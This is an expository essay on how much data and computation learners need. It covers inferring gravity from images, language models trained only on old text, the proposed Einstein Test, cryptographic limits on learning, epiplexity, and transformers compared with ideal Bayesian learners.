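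The weakest of titotal's arguments is that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts heavily against an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. A prior based on program length hardly penalises size, because a program can specify 10²⁵ in a few characters. Readers of his post also replied that anyone who has thought of attraction between masses will soon think of planets. The spaceship is an odd example to use against Einstein, because he started towards general relativity from the idea that acceleration and gravity can't be told apart within a small region.

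titotal saves a trick for the end. The two pictures in his post, an apple and a patch of grass, came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Some readers answered that a picture is evidence about the world of whoever made it, and that a universe without chemistry would contain neither apples nor animators. That is a fair point about what an unlimited learner could use, though it does more for quantum theory, on which chemistry depends, than for curved spacetime. The trick does show that quite different rules can produce the same kind of picture. A learner that can't tell an animation from a photograph has to divide its probability between them, so it has little ground for believing any particular theory of gravity.

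### Kilobytes of law and megabytes of image

Other defenders of the claim compared the size of physical laws with the size of images. One reader guessed that a computer program specifying general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte, whereas images can supply a couple of megabytes. An uncompressed frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains 22 million bits, more than five times as many as one of the alien grids. Three frames contain 66 million bits, compared with about 8,000 in a one-kilobyte program.

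The halving bound allows 66 million bits to identify an 8,000-bit theory, but most of a photograph's bits record sensor noise and the details of one particular apple. The three webcam frames contain 66 million bits, yet they provide only 10⁻¹⁴ bits of evidence for distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's.

Another reader objected that the learner must specify more than the laws. To predict pixels from Newtonian gravity, it must also assume that there is a camera, that the camera is taking a picture, and that this is happening on a planet with apples on it. The reader argued that these "bridge rules" take far more bits than the laws, so a learner that penalises all bits equally might prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules. The first reader replied that perhaps a hundred or a thousand assumptions, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, would be enough, and that these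 could fit into a few megabytes. Nobody in the discussion had a calculation to settle the matter.

Comparing the length of a physical theory with the number of bits it saves makes the disagreement more definite. Suppose that the theory and its bridge rules take a megabyte more to specify than a crude alternative such as "a red patch moves down the grid at an increasing speed". To give a shorter total description, the theory must predict the pixels well enough to save more than eight million additional bits, about an eighth of everything in the three frames. If it took only a kilobyte more to specify, a saving of about 0.01% would be enough. Modelling reflections and shadows might save that much, but sensor noise allows no saving, since no theory can predict it. Existing lossless image compressors mostly predict each pixel from its neighbours and do not model the scene. This suggests that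 physics does not shorten the description at this scale, but the evidence is weak because these programs also have to run quickly.

Bridge rules matter less when comparing Newton with Einstein. Both theories need descriptions of the same camera, planet and apple, which add the same length to each, so the ranking depends on which law is shorter. titotal thinks Newton's obviously is. Some readers disagreed, arguing that Einstein's field equations are short for anyone fluent in the mathematics of curved space, and that Newton's theory looks simple to us partly because we assume space is flat. They also thought that asking which theory one would program into a simulation conflates how quick a law is to compute with how short it is to state.

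The two sides agreed more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both accepted that general relativity is a natural theory for someone who knows, as Einstein did, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. Three frames contain neither the equations nor that evidence. Some readers hoped to recover them from the light in the picture, by estimating its spectrum from the blurred colours at the edges of the apple. But an ordinary camera records only three numbers per pixel, through filters unknown to the learner, and a great many different spectra could produce the same three numbers. One of the most persistent advocates of general relativity's simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim and thought it might be an overstatement.

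The learner must also work out how the file represents an image. A sceptical reader calculated that 64 bits can be divided among three colour channels in 1,953 ways and among five in 595,665 ways. Picking the right one of the 595,665 takes only about 19 bits of information, and the learner can recognise it because it makes neighbouring pixels similar. A compressed video file would be much harder to decode, and a properly encrypted one would be hopeless for any real machine, although a learner with unlimited computing power could still decode both given enough data.

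The middle reading of Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only if general relativity's place on the list of hypotheses comes almost entirely from the prior. The webcam footage can support the idea of solid objects that accelerate downwards, but it can't raise general relativity relative to Newton's theory, and there is a good chance that cruder theories would still rank above both.

### Models that have read only old text

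Einstein had much more evidence than a falling apple, and a language model can be given roughly what he had. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have far more information than the theoretical minimum, since the written record already contained Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's success shows that what people knew was enough for at least one person to develop the theory. If the model failed, the problem would therefore lie in the model or its training, or perhaps in the choice of texts.

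Michael Hla has tried something similar with earlier physics. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, according to his model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Each token is one of 32,768 possibilities, so the corpus holds at most 330 billion bits. Hla then trained the model on physics texts, and after that on 32,489 question-and-answer pairs from which he had removed strong opinions and old-fashioned moral judgements. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages, which leaves little room for a long derivation.

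Hla then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about observations that the physics it had learned could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes prompts that present evidence for the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), black-body radiation (the glow of hot objects) or radioactive decay, and the model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and he names a later one, v11, as the best.

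Explaining why an old theory fails is a smaller task than finding its replacement, so 0.58 is not a rate of discovery. The three puzzles also led to quantum and nuclear physics, not to general relativity. Hla picked the version from step 385 of training because its score peaked there, and picking a version this way tends to give a higher score than it would get on new problems.

Later knowledge could have reached the model in several ways, most simply through its training texts. *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the page for the main collection, describes every document as published before 1900. But the physics texts for the version with the 32,489 question-and-answer pairs run up to 1905. Max Planck introduced his quantum explanation of black-body radiation in December 1900, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity as the transformation of atoms in 1902 and 1903. That version may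 therefore have been trained on the answers to two of the three puzzles. Hla built a separate version that avoids this problem, and *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes its five passes over physics texts from before 1900.

Wrong dates are another risk. The main collection includes issues of newspapers such as the *Vermont Phœnix*, which ran from 1834 to 1955, so one wrong date could let in twentieth-century news. The collection contains scanning errors, such as "Oossack" for "Cossack", and dates are no easier to scan than words.

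Training by reward can leak later physics to the model in a less obvious way, because whoever designs the rewards knows how the physics turned out. Even a single pass or fail at each of the 385 steps could carry up to 385 bits in total, which is ample for pointing to a particular theory. The model would probably absorb only a small part of this, but it means that a test can be contaminated even if the corpus contains no later physics. Prompts can also give the model hindsight. A prompt about the photoelectric effect spares the model from deciding which of many puzzles deserves attention, as a physicist in 1900 had to do.

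*History LLMs* describes models whose training texts end closer to the date Hassabis proposed. They have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of newspapers, books, letters and government documents up to 1913. Even two years matter in a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, because a model has less left to discover the more it has read of Einstein's early work on the theory. In 1911 Einstein predicted that gravity bends light, though by only half the right amount. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already used curved spacetime but had the wrong field equations.

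The largest of these models was trained on text too recent for that test. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. By then, general relativity had been in print for fifteen years, and eleven years had passed since newspapers reported Eddington's eclipse results. Willison (2026) attributes the model to Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, and notes that American copyright had expired on everything published before 1931.

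| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training tokens | General relativity in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1899 (physics texts to 1904 in one version) | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | No |
| Models in *History LLMs* | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion | Early steps at most |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Yes |

talkie can test other things. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* lists measures of surprise, programming tests and a comparison with a modern twin. (Its figure of 2.6 trillion training tokens is ten times the one the makers give.) Surprise is useful because the makers can compare the probabilities that the model gives to texts from before and after its cut-off. If it finds a later event strangely unsurprising, it has either made a good forecast or seen something it should not have. Programming is a good test of learning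 from a few examples, since there were no programming languages in 1930. A modern twin helps to separate the effect of the old text from the effects of the model's size and training.

The makers also drew talkie's question-and-answer training from reference works published before 1931, which removes one way for later knowledge to leak into the model. When the model came out, Willison hoped they would also release the training data, which would let outsiders search it for later text.

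### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 five researchers proposed a general procedure for such experiments, called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers of the AI system which one, and assembles the knowledge available before it. For special relativity, that means everything up to 1905. The testers check that the system has had no access to anything else, then give it the problem scientists of the time faced, such as the odd behaviour of light. The system passes if it produces a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

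Unlike Hla's model or the superintelligence at the webcam, the candidate may ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the result if scientists of the period could have obtained it. Otherwise the candidate may design its own approach, and the team must arrange the experiment. This partly answers titotal's main complaint, that intelligence cannot replace a measurement made for the purpose. It also makes the test fairer to an efficient learner, which can ask for the result that best distinguishes between the theories it still considers possible.

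The proposers worry that a problem statement could leak information by highlighting the facts that turned out to be crucial, which they call a "guiding hand". They also want the run to end when the candidate claims success, presents a wrong answer as correct, or gives up. Ending the run at the first wrong answer is sensible, because a system that could submit a thousand theories and have each one judged would get information from the judges as well as from nature.

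The proposal reports no results and does not specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. A single pass or fail gives little information about the system's ability, and there are few discoveries on the scale of relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics to test it on. A few passes would be impressive but would leave considerable uncertainty about how often the system would succeed on unsolved problems.

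## Proofs for learners with limited computing power

A model that failed to reach general relativity from the physics of 1911 might have had enough data but too little computing power. The proofs so far put no limit on computation. When computation is limited, a learner may need far more examples than information theory requires, and on some problems no number of examples is enough.

### A seed of 256 bits

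A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, and a learner that knows the program but not the seed tries to predict the output one bit at a time.

A learner with unlimited computing power can run the program on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and discard every seed whose output does not match the bits seen so far. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining false seeds. After 263 bits, the chance that any false seed is left is below 1%, and from then on the learner can predict every bit. Its total loss is at most 256 bits, even if the output is a trillion bits long.

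A feasible learner cannot search like this. A billion computers that each tested a billion billion seeds a second would need more than 10⁴² years to try them all. Cryptographers believe that good generators allow no shortcut. If they are right, a feasible learner will never predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, and its loss over a trillion bits will be about a trillion bits. Their belief assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, but nobody has proved that any exist.

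Such generators are in everyday use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that JAX, a software library for training neural networks, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Web text also contains many strings that look random, such as encrypted keys and checksums. If a model's loss on them stays flat, we cannot tell from the loss whether they are random or follow a rule the model cannot feasibly compute.

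### A thousand switches and a lamp

A little noise can make an easy problem apparently hopeless while barely changing the amount of data it requires. For example, a lamp might be wired to some of a thousand switches and be on when an odd number of the wired switches are on. A learner sees random switch settings, each with the state of the lamp, and has to work out which switches are wired. Computer scientists call this learning a parity function. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible wirings, so the learner needs 1,000 bits of information, and each observation of the lamp supplies at most one bit.

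If the observations are reliable, each one is an equation about the wiring. The learner can solve the equations by elimination, adding one to another to cancel unknowns. A few equations may be redundant, but 1,010 random ones determine the wiring with probability above 99.9%. The calculation takes a few hundred million elementary steps, which a laptop completes in under a second.

If one report in ten about the lamp is wrong, each report carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 1,900 observations. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only slightly more than that, because it can compare all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wirings and pick the one that contradicts the fewest reports. Elimination fails because adding two equations also adds their errors. The sum of two reports is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of twenty is wrong 49% of the time. Cancelling a thousand unknowns requires adding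 hundreds of reports, and their sum is almost no more accurate than a coin toss.

The learner could instead pick 1,000 reports and hope they are all correct, but this would work about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. The fastest algorithm in Servedio's survey, by Avrim Blum and colleagues, takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n switches. For a thousand switches that is around 10³⁰ steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. The algorithm also needs a vast number of observations, because it looks for groups of them that nearly cancel, so that it adds only a few reports at a time. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

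A learner that can set the switches avoids the difficulty by flipping one switch at a time and checking whether the lamp changes. Each comparison is wrong 18% of the time, so the learner makes 45 comparisons per switch, moving the other switches to new positions between comparisons, and takes the majority result. This requires 90,000 observations, nearly fifty times the minimum, but the only calculation is counting, and the learner gets the whole wiring right more than 99% of the time. Well-chosen experiments can therefore reduce computation even when they use more data.

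Some limits on learning parity rest on no unproven assumption and apply even when every report is correct. Elimination has to store up to a thousand equations of a thousand bits each. Finzi and colleagues recount that Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner needs exponentially many random observations if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient learner can find the wiring if it receives only approximate averages over many observations, such as how often the lamp is on when switches 3 and 7 are both on. Neural networks learn under a similar but not identical restriction, because the training program averages its adjustments over a batch of examples. A network may therefore fail on a problem that elimination solves in a second.

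### Circuits and ciphers

Parity is a single family of rules, but a much more general result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as "and", "or" and "not". A circuit of feasible size can carry out any calculation that a computer finishes in a reasonable time, including the one a language model performs for each token.

Learning such circuits takes surprisingly little data. A circuit with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 two-input gates takes about 31 bits per gate to describe, or 310,000 bits in all. With about 21 million random examples, the Occam bound gives 99% confidence that every circuit of this size that fits them will err on at most 1% of future cases. Servedio states the general rule, proved without any assumption about computational difficulty, that all polynomial-size circuits can be learned from a polynomial number of examples. Polynomial-size circuits are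 those whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

The obstacle is finding a circuit that fits. The only known method that works for all such circuits is a search whose running time grows exponentially. In this example, it might have to check 2³¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

Leslie Valiant noted in 1984 that cryptography gives a reason to expect no fast method for learning small circuits in general. A pseudorandom function is a small circuit with a secret key, and no feasible learner can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even by choosing the inputs. Kearns and Valiant later made a similar argument from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can make as many examples of correct decryption as she likes by encrypting messages of her own. If she could efficiently learn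 to decrypt from these examples, she could read messages meant for the key's owner. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient method can learn to decrypt from examples, however many it has.

These results assume that the cryptography is secure, and no one knows how to prove them without any assumption. If P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then a learner could always quickly find a circuit that fits the data. A proof that learning circuits is hard would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Cryptography needs an even stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a cipher has to be hard to break in typical cases and not only in the worst ones.

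Such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that several learning problems are hard if a new conjecture about random logic puzzles is true. Other researchers soon disproved the conjecture by finding an efficient algorithm. Daniely and others have since proved many of the same results from more standard assumptions.

### Buying speed with data

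More data doesn't help a learner break a good cipher, but on other problems it can replace computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs such problems from logic puzzles. Each puzzle has n yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions they must satisfy. Most examples give the learner no information. A useful example contains the whole puzzle and one digit of its encoded solution. The encoding is an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the learner can recover the solution even when some digits are missing.

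An unlimited learner needs only one useful example, because it can solve the puzzle and predict every other digit. A feasible learner can collect most of the digits without solving the puzzle, but it then needs a number of examples proportional to n.

How far the feasible learner can reduce this number depends on how hard the puzzles are. Blanc and colleagues prove that if no fast algorithm can solve them all, even one that makes random choices, then a number of examples proportional to log n is too few for any fast learner. Under the stronger assumption that the puzzles take exponential time, the threshold is sharp. A learner with slightly too few examples, though still a fixed fraction of n, needs exponential time, but a constant factor more examples lets it learn quickly. Earlier proofs of such trade-offs relied on cryptographic or other assumptions that problems are hard in typical cases.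 The new proof assumes only that the puzzles are hard in the worst case, which is more likely to hold.

The problem is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary language contains many puzzles like it. But a textbook may similarly state a difficult problem on one page and print the answer on another, and a model that sees the answer often enough never has to derive it. A model that uses a thousand times more examples than a learner with unlimited computing power could therefore still be close to the best learner with limited computing power.

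### Epiplexity

Shannon's entropy is a poor description of what a bounded learner gets from data, since it assigns only 256 bits to a trillion digits that no feasible learner can predict. Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that take the learner's limits into account. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T. Among these programs, P* is the one that minimises

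|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The sum is a code length, the number of bits a sender needs to transmit first the program and then the data with the program's help. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy is the rest of the sum, the average of log₂(1/P*(X)). Epiplexity measures the structure that the learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to it.

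A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes a fair coin. The pattern 01 repeated endlessly has little of either. A million bits from a secure generator with a 256-bit seed have about the same time-bounded entropy and epiplexity as a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove this for every polynomial time limit, assuming the generator is secure.

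The measures are meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes. In Shannon's theory, no fixed procedure can create information, yet programs improve by practising against themselves. The theory also implies that the order of the data makes no difference, but language models predict English better forwards than backwards. Finally, it implies that nothing predicts a data set better than the process that produced it, but a model can acquire skills which that process never used.

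Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can create structure using cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are 256 rules, so eight bits specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and both measures were low. Under rule 30, the model made no progress, so the output counted as random. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly for a long time and the epiplexity was high.

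The result for rule 30 shows a weakness in the method. Finzi and colleagues describe the rule's output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but a short program can apply the rule 48 times with just 3,072 cell updates, far less work than training a neural network. By their own definition, then, the final row has almost no time-bounded entropy once the starting row is known. The estimate was high because the network did not find this program. In another experiment, they let a model work through the steps of rule 54 one by one. Above a certain amount of computation, the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned to simulate the rule.

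### What AlphaZero gets from the rules

In 2018, DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and a learning procedure but no human games, and it became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes megabytes to store, although the rules and the learning procedure fit into a short program.

This seems to break the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about the truth. AlphaZero generates its practice games from the rules, so the games cannot contain more information about good chess than the rules do.

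The inequality holds because the rules determine which moves are best. An unlimited learner could find the best move in every position by tracing every possible game backwards from its end. Once it knows the rules, it has no uncertainty about good chess, so the practice games give it zero bits of information. A feasible learner can't trace all the games, so it can know the rules perfectly and still be very uncertain about the best move. AlphaZero reduces that uncertainty by computing instead of collecting data. The megabytes in its network are useful only because computing power is limited; with vastly more of it, the short program that traces every game would play better.

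AlphaZero therefore gains usable knowledge of things the rules already implied. Self-play cannot reveal anything the rules don't determine, such as who won the world championship in 1972 or which mistakes a particular opponent tends to make. The same distinction applies to training a language model on text written by a model. Such text may help it with mathematics, where the answers follow from the axioms, but cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

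### Order and hidden causes

A learner with limited computing power can easily predict the product of two large primes from the primes, but not the primes from the product. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order of the data matters in this way if one-way permutations exist, which is also unproven.

They also tested the effect of data order on chess games from Lichess. One model saw the moves of each game and then the final position, and another saw the final position first. Predicting moves from the final position is harder, and with enough computation this order gave both a higher time-bounded entropy and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. At least in this one comparison, the model with the higher pretraining loss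 had learned more that was useful for later tasks.

A model may also need skills that the source of its data did not need. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with rule 30. They ran 32 cells for four steps and hid some of the starting cells from the model. The loss approached the theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

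In an easier version, they generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, which the program that generated the sequences never had to do.

### Text against images

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level, and it can also be calculated from the published loss curve of a large language model. Jeon and Van Roy proved that the total excess loss equals the information gained for an ideal learner, but for any other learner it includes waste, because a model that needs twice as many examples to make the same improvement has about twice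 the area without having learned more. Finzi and colleagues choose the model size and training length that give the shortest total code, which limits this waste but cannot correct for a weakness that all their networks share.

Finzi and colleagues' more careful method uses two models. A teacher trained on real data generates new data, and a student learns from the new data. At each step, the method counts the bits needed to specify the teacher's output to someone who has the student's predictions. The total is the length of a message from which a receiver could rebuild the student. This method is typically two to ten times slower than their other one, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

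Finzi and colleagues used the careful method to compare web pages, chess games and images. They trained models with up to 160 million parameters on at most five billion tokens, within a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. The comparison may understate the epiplexity of images in general, because the image set, CIFAR-5M, consists of small pictures generated by another model, which may contain less structure than photographs.

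Language also had the highest epiplexity when Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to extend the estimates to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Video had less epiplexity than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other. Replacing pixels with a coarser code for image patches raised the epiplexity of images considerably. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the code lets a model concentrate on what a picture shows. Part of the increase may also occur because each token of the coarser code covers more of a picture, so a trillion tokens cover more pictures.

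They suggest that the ranking partly explains why pretraining on text helps with so many other tasks while pretraining on images does not. They add that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. A large archive of chess games could have high epiplexity but be of little use to a model translating French.

The estimates also lack a firm lower limit. A working code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest total code, and the split of the total between structure and randomness can be wrong in either direction. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data, but that logarithm is only about 40 for a trillion bits. Their much larger figures for text could shrink if someone found a shorter program that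 predicts the same text equally well in the same time.

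## Experiments on artificial data where the best learner is known

Nobody knows the shortest program that predicts English, so nobody can say exactly how much a model trained on English has missed. But experimenters who generate their own data choose the hypotheses and their prior probabilities, so they can calculate the ideal learner's predictions at every step and measure in bits how much worse a model's predictions are.

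Suppose a computer picks a coin's chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, and then tosses the coin. After seven heads in ten tosses, the ideal learner puts the chance of another head at (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67%. If the computer instead picks either 20% or 80% with equal probability, the same tosses favour 80% by 256 to 1, and the correct forecast is just under 80%. A model trained on many such sequences, each from a new coin, can learn which values are likely, but it still has to infer the next coin's chance of heads from the tosses in its prompt.

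In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, one on each kind of coin. They tested both on coins with biases of 20% and 80%. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other model. The difference between the two ideal learners was 2.290 bits, so the better prior helped the transformers almost exactly as much as it helped the ideal learners.

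Hidden structure is harder to learn. In another experiment, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of states, and each half of the pair changed according to its own random rule. The table matching symbols to pairs was different in every sequence, so the model had to work it out each time. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal learner's excess loss was 0.0378 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had an excess of 0.13 to 0.14 bits, slightly worse than a learner that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. Excess loss at this stage falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so the eight-layer models needed about 5% more symbols than the ideal learner to reach the same loss.

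A model can match the ideal learner and still predict badly if its prior is wrong. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of independent parts, then scrambled the symbols so that the parts were no longer independent. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits per symbol higher than that of a forecaster who knew the new source. An ideal learner with the old prior had an excess loss of 2.299 bits, which would never fall below about 2.24. The new source was not among the possibilities that either learner considered.

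These comparisons count only the data in the prompt. The experimenters gave the ideal learner the prior, but the transformer had to learn it from a large number of training sequences. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the gap between a simplified transformer and the ideal learner into two parts. One arises because a network of limited size can only approximate the ideal forecast, and the other because the network was trained on a limited number of tasks.

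### How the shortfall grows with the prompt

The idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference goes back at least to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The paper proved that, under certain conditions, a model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples in the prompt goes to infinity. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on simple mathematical functions. As the transformers were given more examples of a new function, their errors fell much as those of the best known methods did.

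Learners with similar performance curves can need different numbers of examples. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how many were needed. Each of their functions was a sum of up to ten pairs of sine and cosine waves with random strengths, plus noise. The prompt listed points on the function's curve, and the transformer had to predict the curve's height at a new position. The ideal learner considers all ten levels of complexity and weights each by its probability given the points.

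The transformer needed at most about 10% more examples than the ideal learner to reach the easier levels of accuracy, which took an average of 19 examples or fewer. It needed about 20% more for fairly high accuracy and about 45% more for the highest levels it reached. Joo and Klabjan also compared it with standard statistical methods that settle on a single level of complexity. The transformer did better than these methods with short prompts but worse with long ones, and in about a fifth of cases it missed the most demanding targets even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods used.

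The ideal learner's error keeps shrinking with more examples, while the gap between the transformer's error and the ideal learner's levels off after a few examples. Joo and Klabjan illustrate the consequence with an ideal error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the constant gap is a tenth of the target error, the transformer needs 23% more examples than the ideal learner to reach the target. If the gap is half the target, it needs four times as many, and if the gap equals the target, it can't reach the target with any number of examples.

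They conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but they assume in their proof that the shortfall never vanishes, and the evidence for this comes from small networks. Larger networks and longer training prompts reduced the shortfall in their experiments but did not change the pattern. A long prompt does not always bring a large shortfall, however. In one experiment with a different kind of source, Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer models stayed within about 0.005 bits per symbol of the ideal learner at 1,024 symbols.

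### Whether current models follow Bayes's rule

A general-purpose language model gets its prior from ordinary text, and nobody can write that prior down. But we can still check whether the model's predictions are consistent with any prior at all. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. For example, the learner who gives heads 67% after seven heads in ten tosses will move to 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail, and the weighted average of these is again 67%.

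Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to the models of the time and found violations. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

The main change in models since then is that many can now reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities are consistent with each other and whether they change correctly with new evidence. Given two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, a model fails the first test if it gives one 60% and the other 50%, because someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 that pay back exactly 1. For the second test, models had to identify a protein in invented worlds with fictional protein classes, choosing experiments and updating their probabilities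 after each result. Models generally violated Bayes's rule without reasoning, but recent models that reasoned calculated the probabilities exactly in the simpler worlds. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct answer in worlds where no formula gives it.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, expressed the shortfall as a number of examples. In their test, numbers scatter around a hidden average with a standard deviation of 60. The prompt lists a few of them and asks for the next. It may also include a hint, such as that the average itself came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. This hint is as precise as (60/10)², or 36, of the listed numbers. If the prompt lists two numbers that average 560, the best forecast is therefore

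(36 × 510 + 2 × 560) / 38 = 513.

In the experiment, such hints were worth 34.6 examples to the ideal learner. Without reasoning, none of the five models that Nguyen and colleagues could test in this mode benefited even a third as much. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B got the full benefit. When the researchers described the same hints as less precise than they were, these three models relied on them less, by about the right amount. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, also reasoned but made arithmetic mistakes.

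The researchers then warned the models that the hint had a 10% chance of being wrong. The hint's value to the ideal learner fell to 5 examples, and nearly all of that value came from checking the hint against the listed numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this value when they used reasoning, but without reasoning they gained only about 1 example's worth from the hint.

The prompt contained the same information whether or not the model used reasoning, so most of the shortfall without reasoning came from too little computation, or the wrong kind, rather than too little data. The test is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because its prompt includes every number needed to apply Bayes's rule, while an ordinary prompt doesn't specify how precise or reliable its instructions are.

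### A language of sixty words

Artificial data can also test what a model learns in its parameters during pretraining. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language of sixty words, divided into six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each category. Five categories appear in a fixed order, and the sixth comes either first or last.

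A model that has learned nothing gives all sixty words the same probability at each of the six positions, so it scores 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits, per sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but has not memorized any training sentences scores one bit for the position of the sixth category plus log₂ 10 bits for each word, or 20.93 bits in all. A score below 20.93 bits on training sentences is a sign of memorization.

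The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible five-word cores, each with every permitted choice and position of the sixth word. In all three models that Wang and colleagues tested, the average loss per sentence fell towards 20.93 bits early in training, for both familiar and new sentences. The smallest model stayed near that level, but the largest later went below it on familiar sentences and became much worse on new ones. It could gain at most one bit per familiar sentence, because the training data held a million sentences, and even a perfect record of them would reduce the average loss only to log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93 bits.

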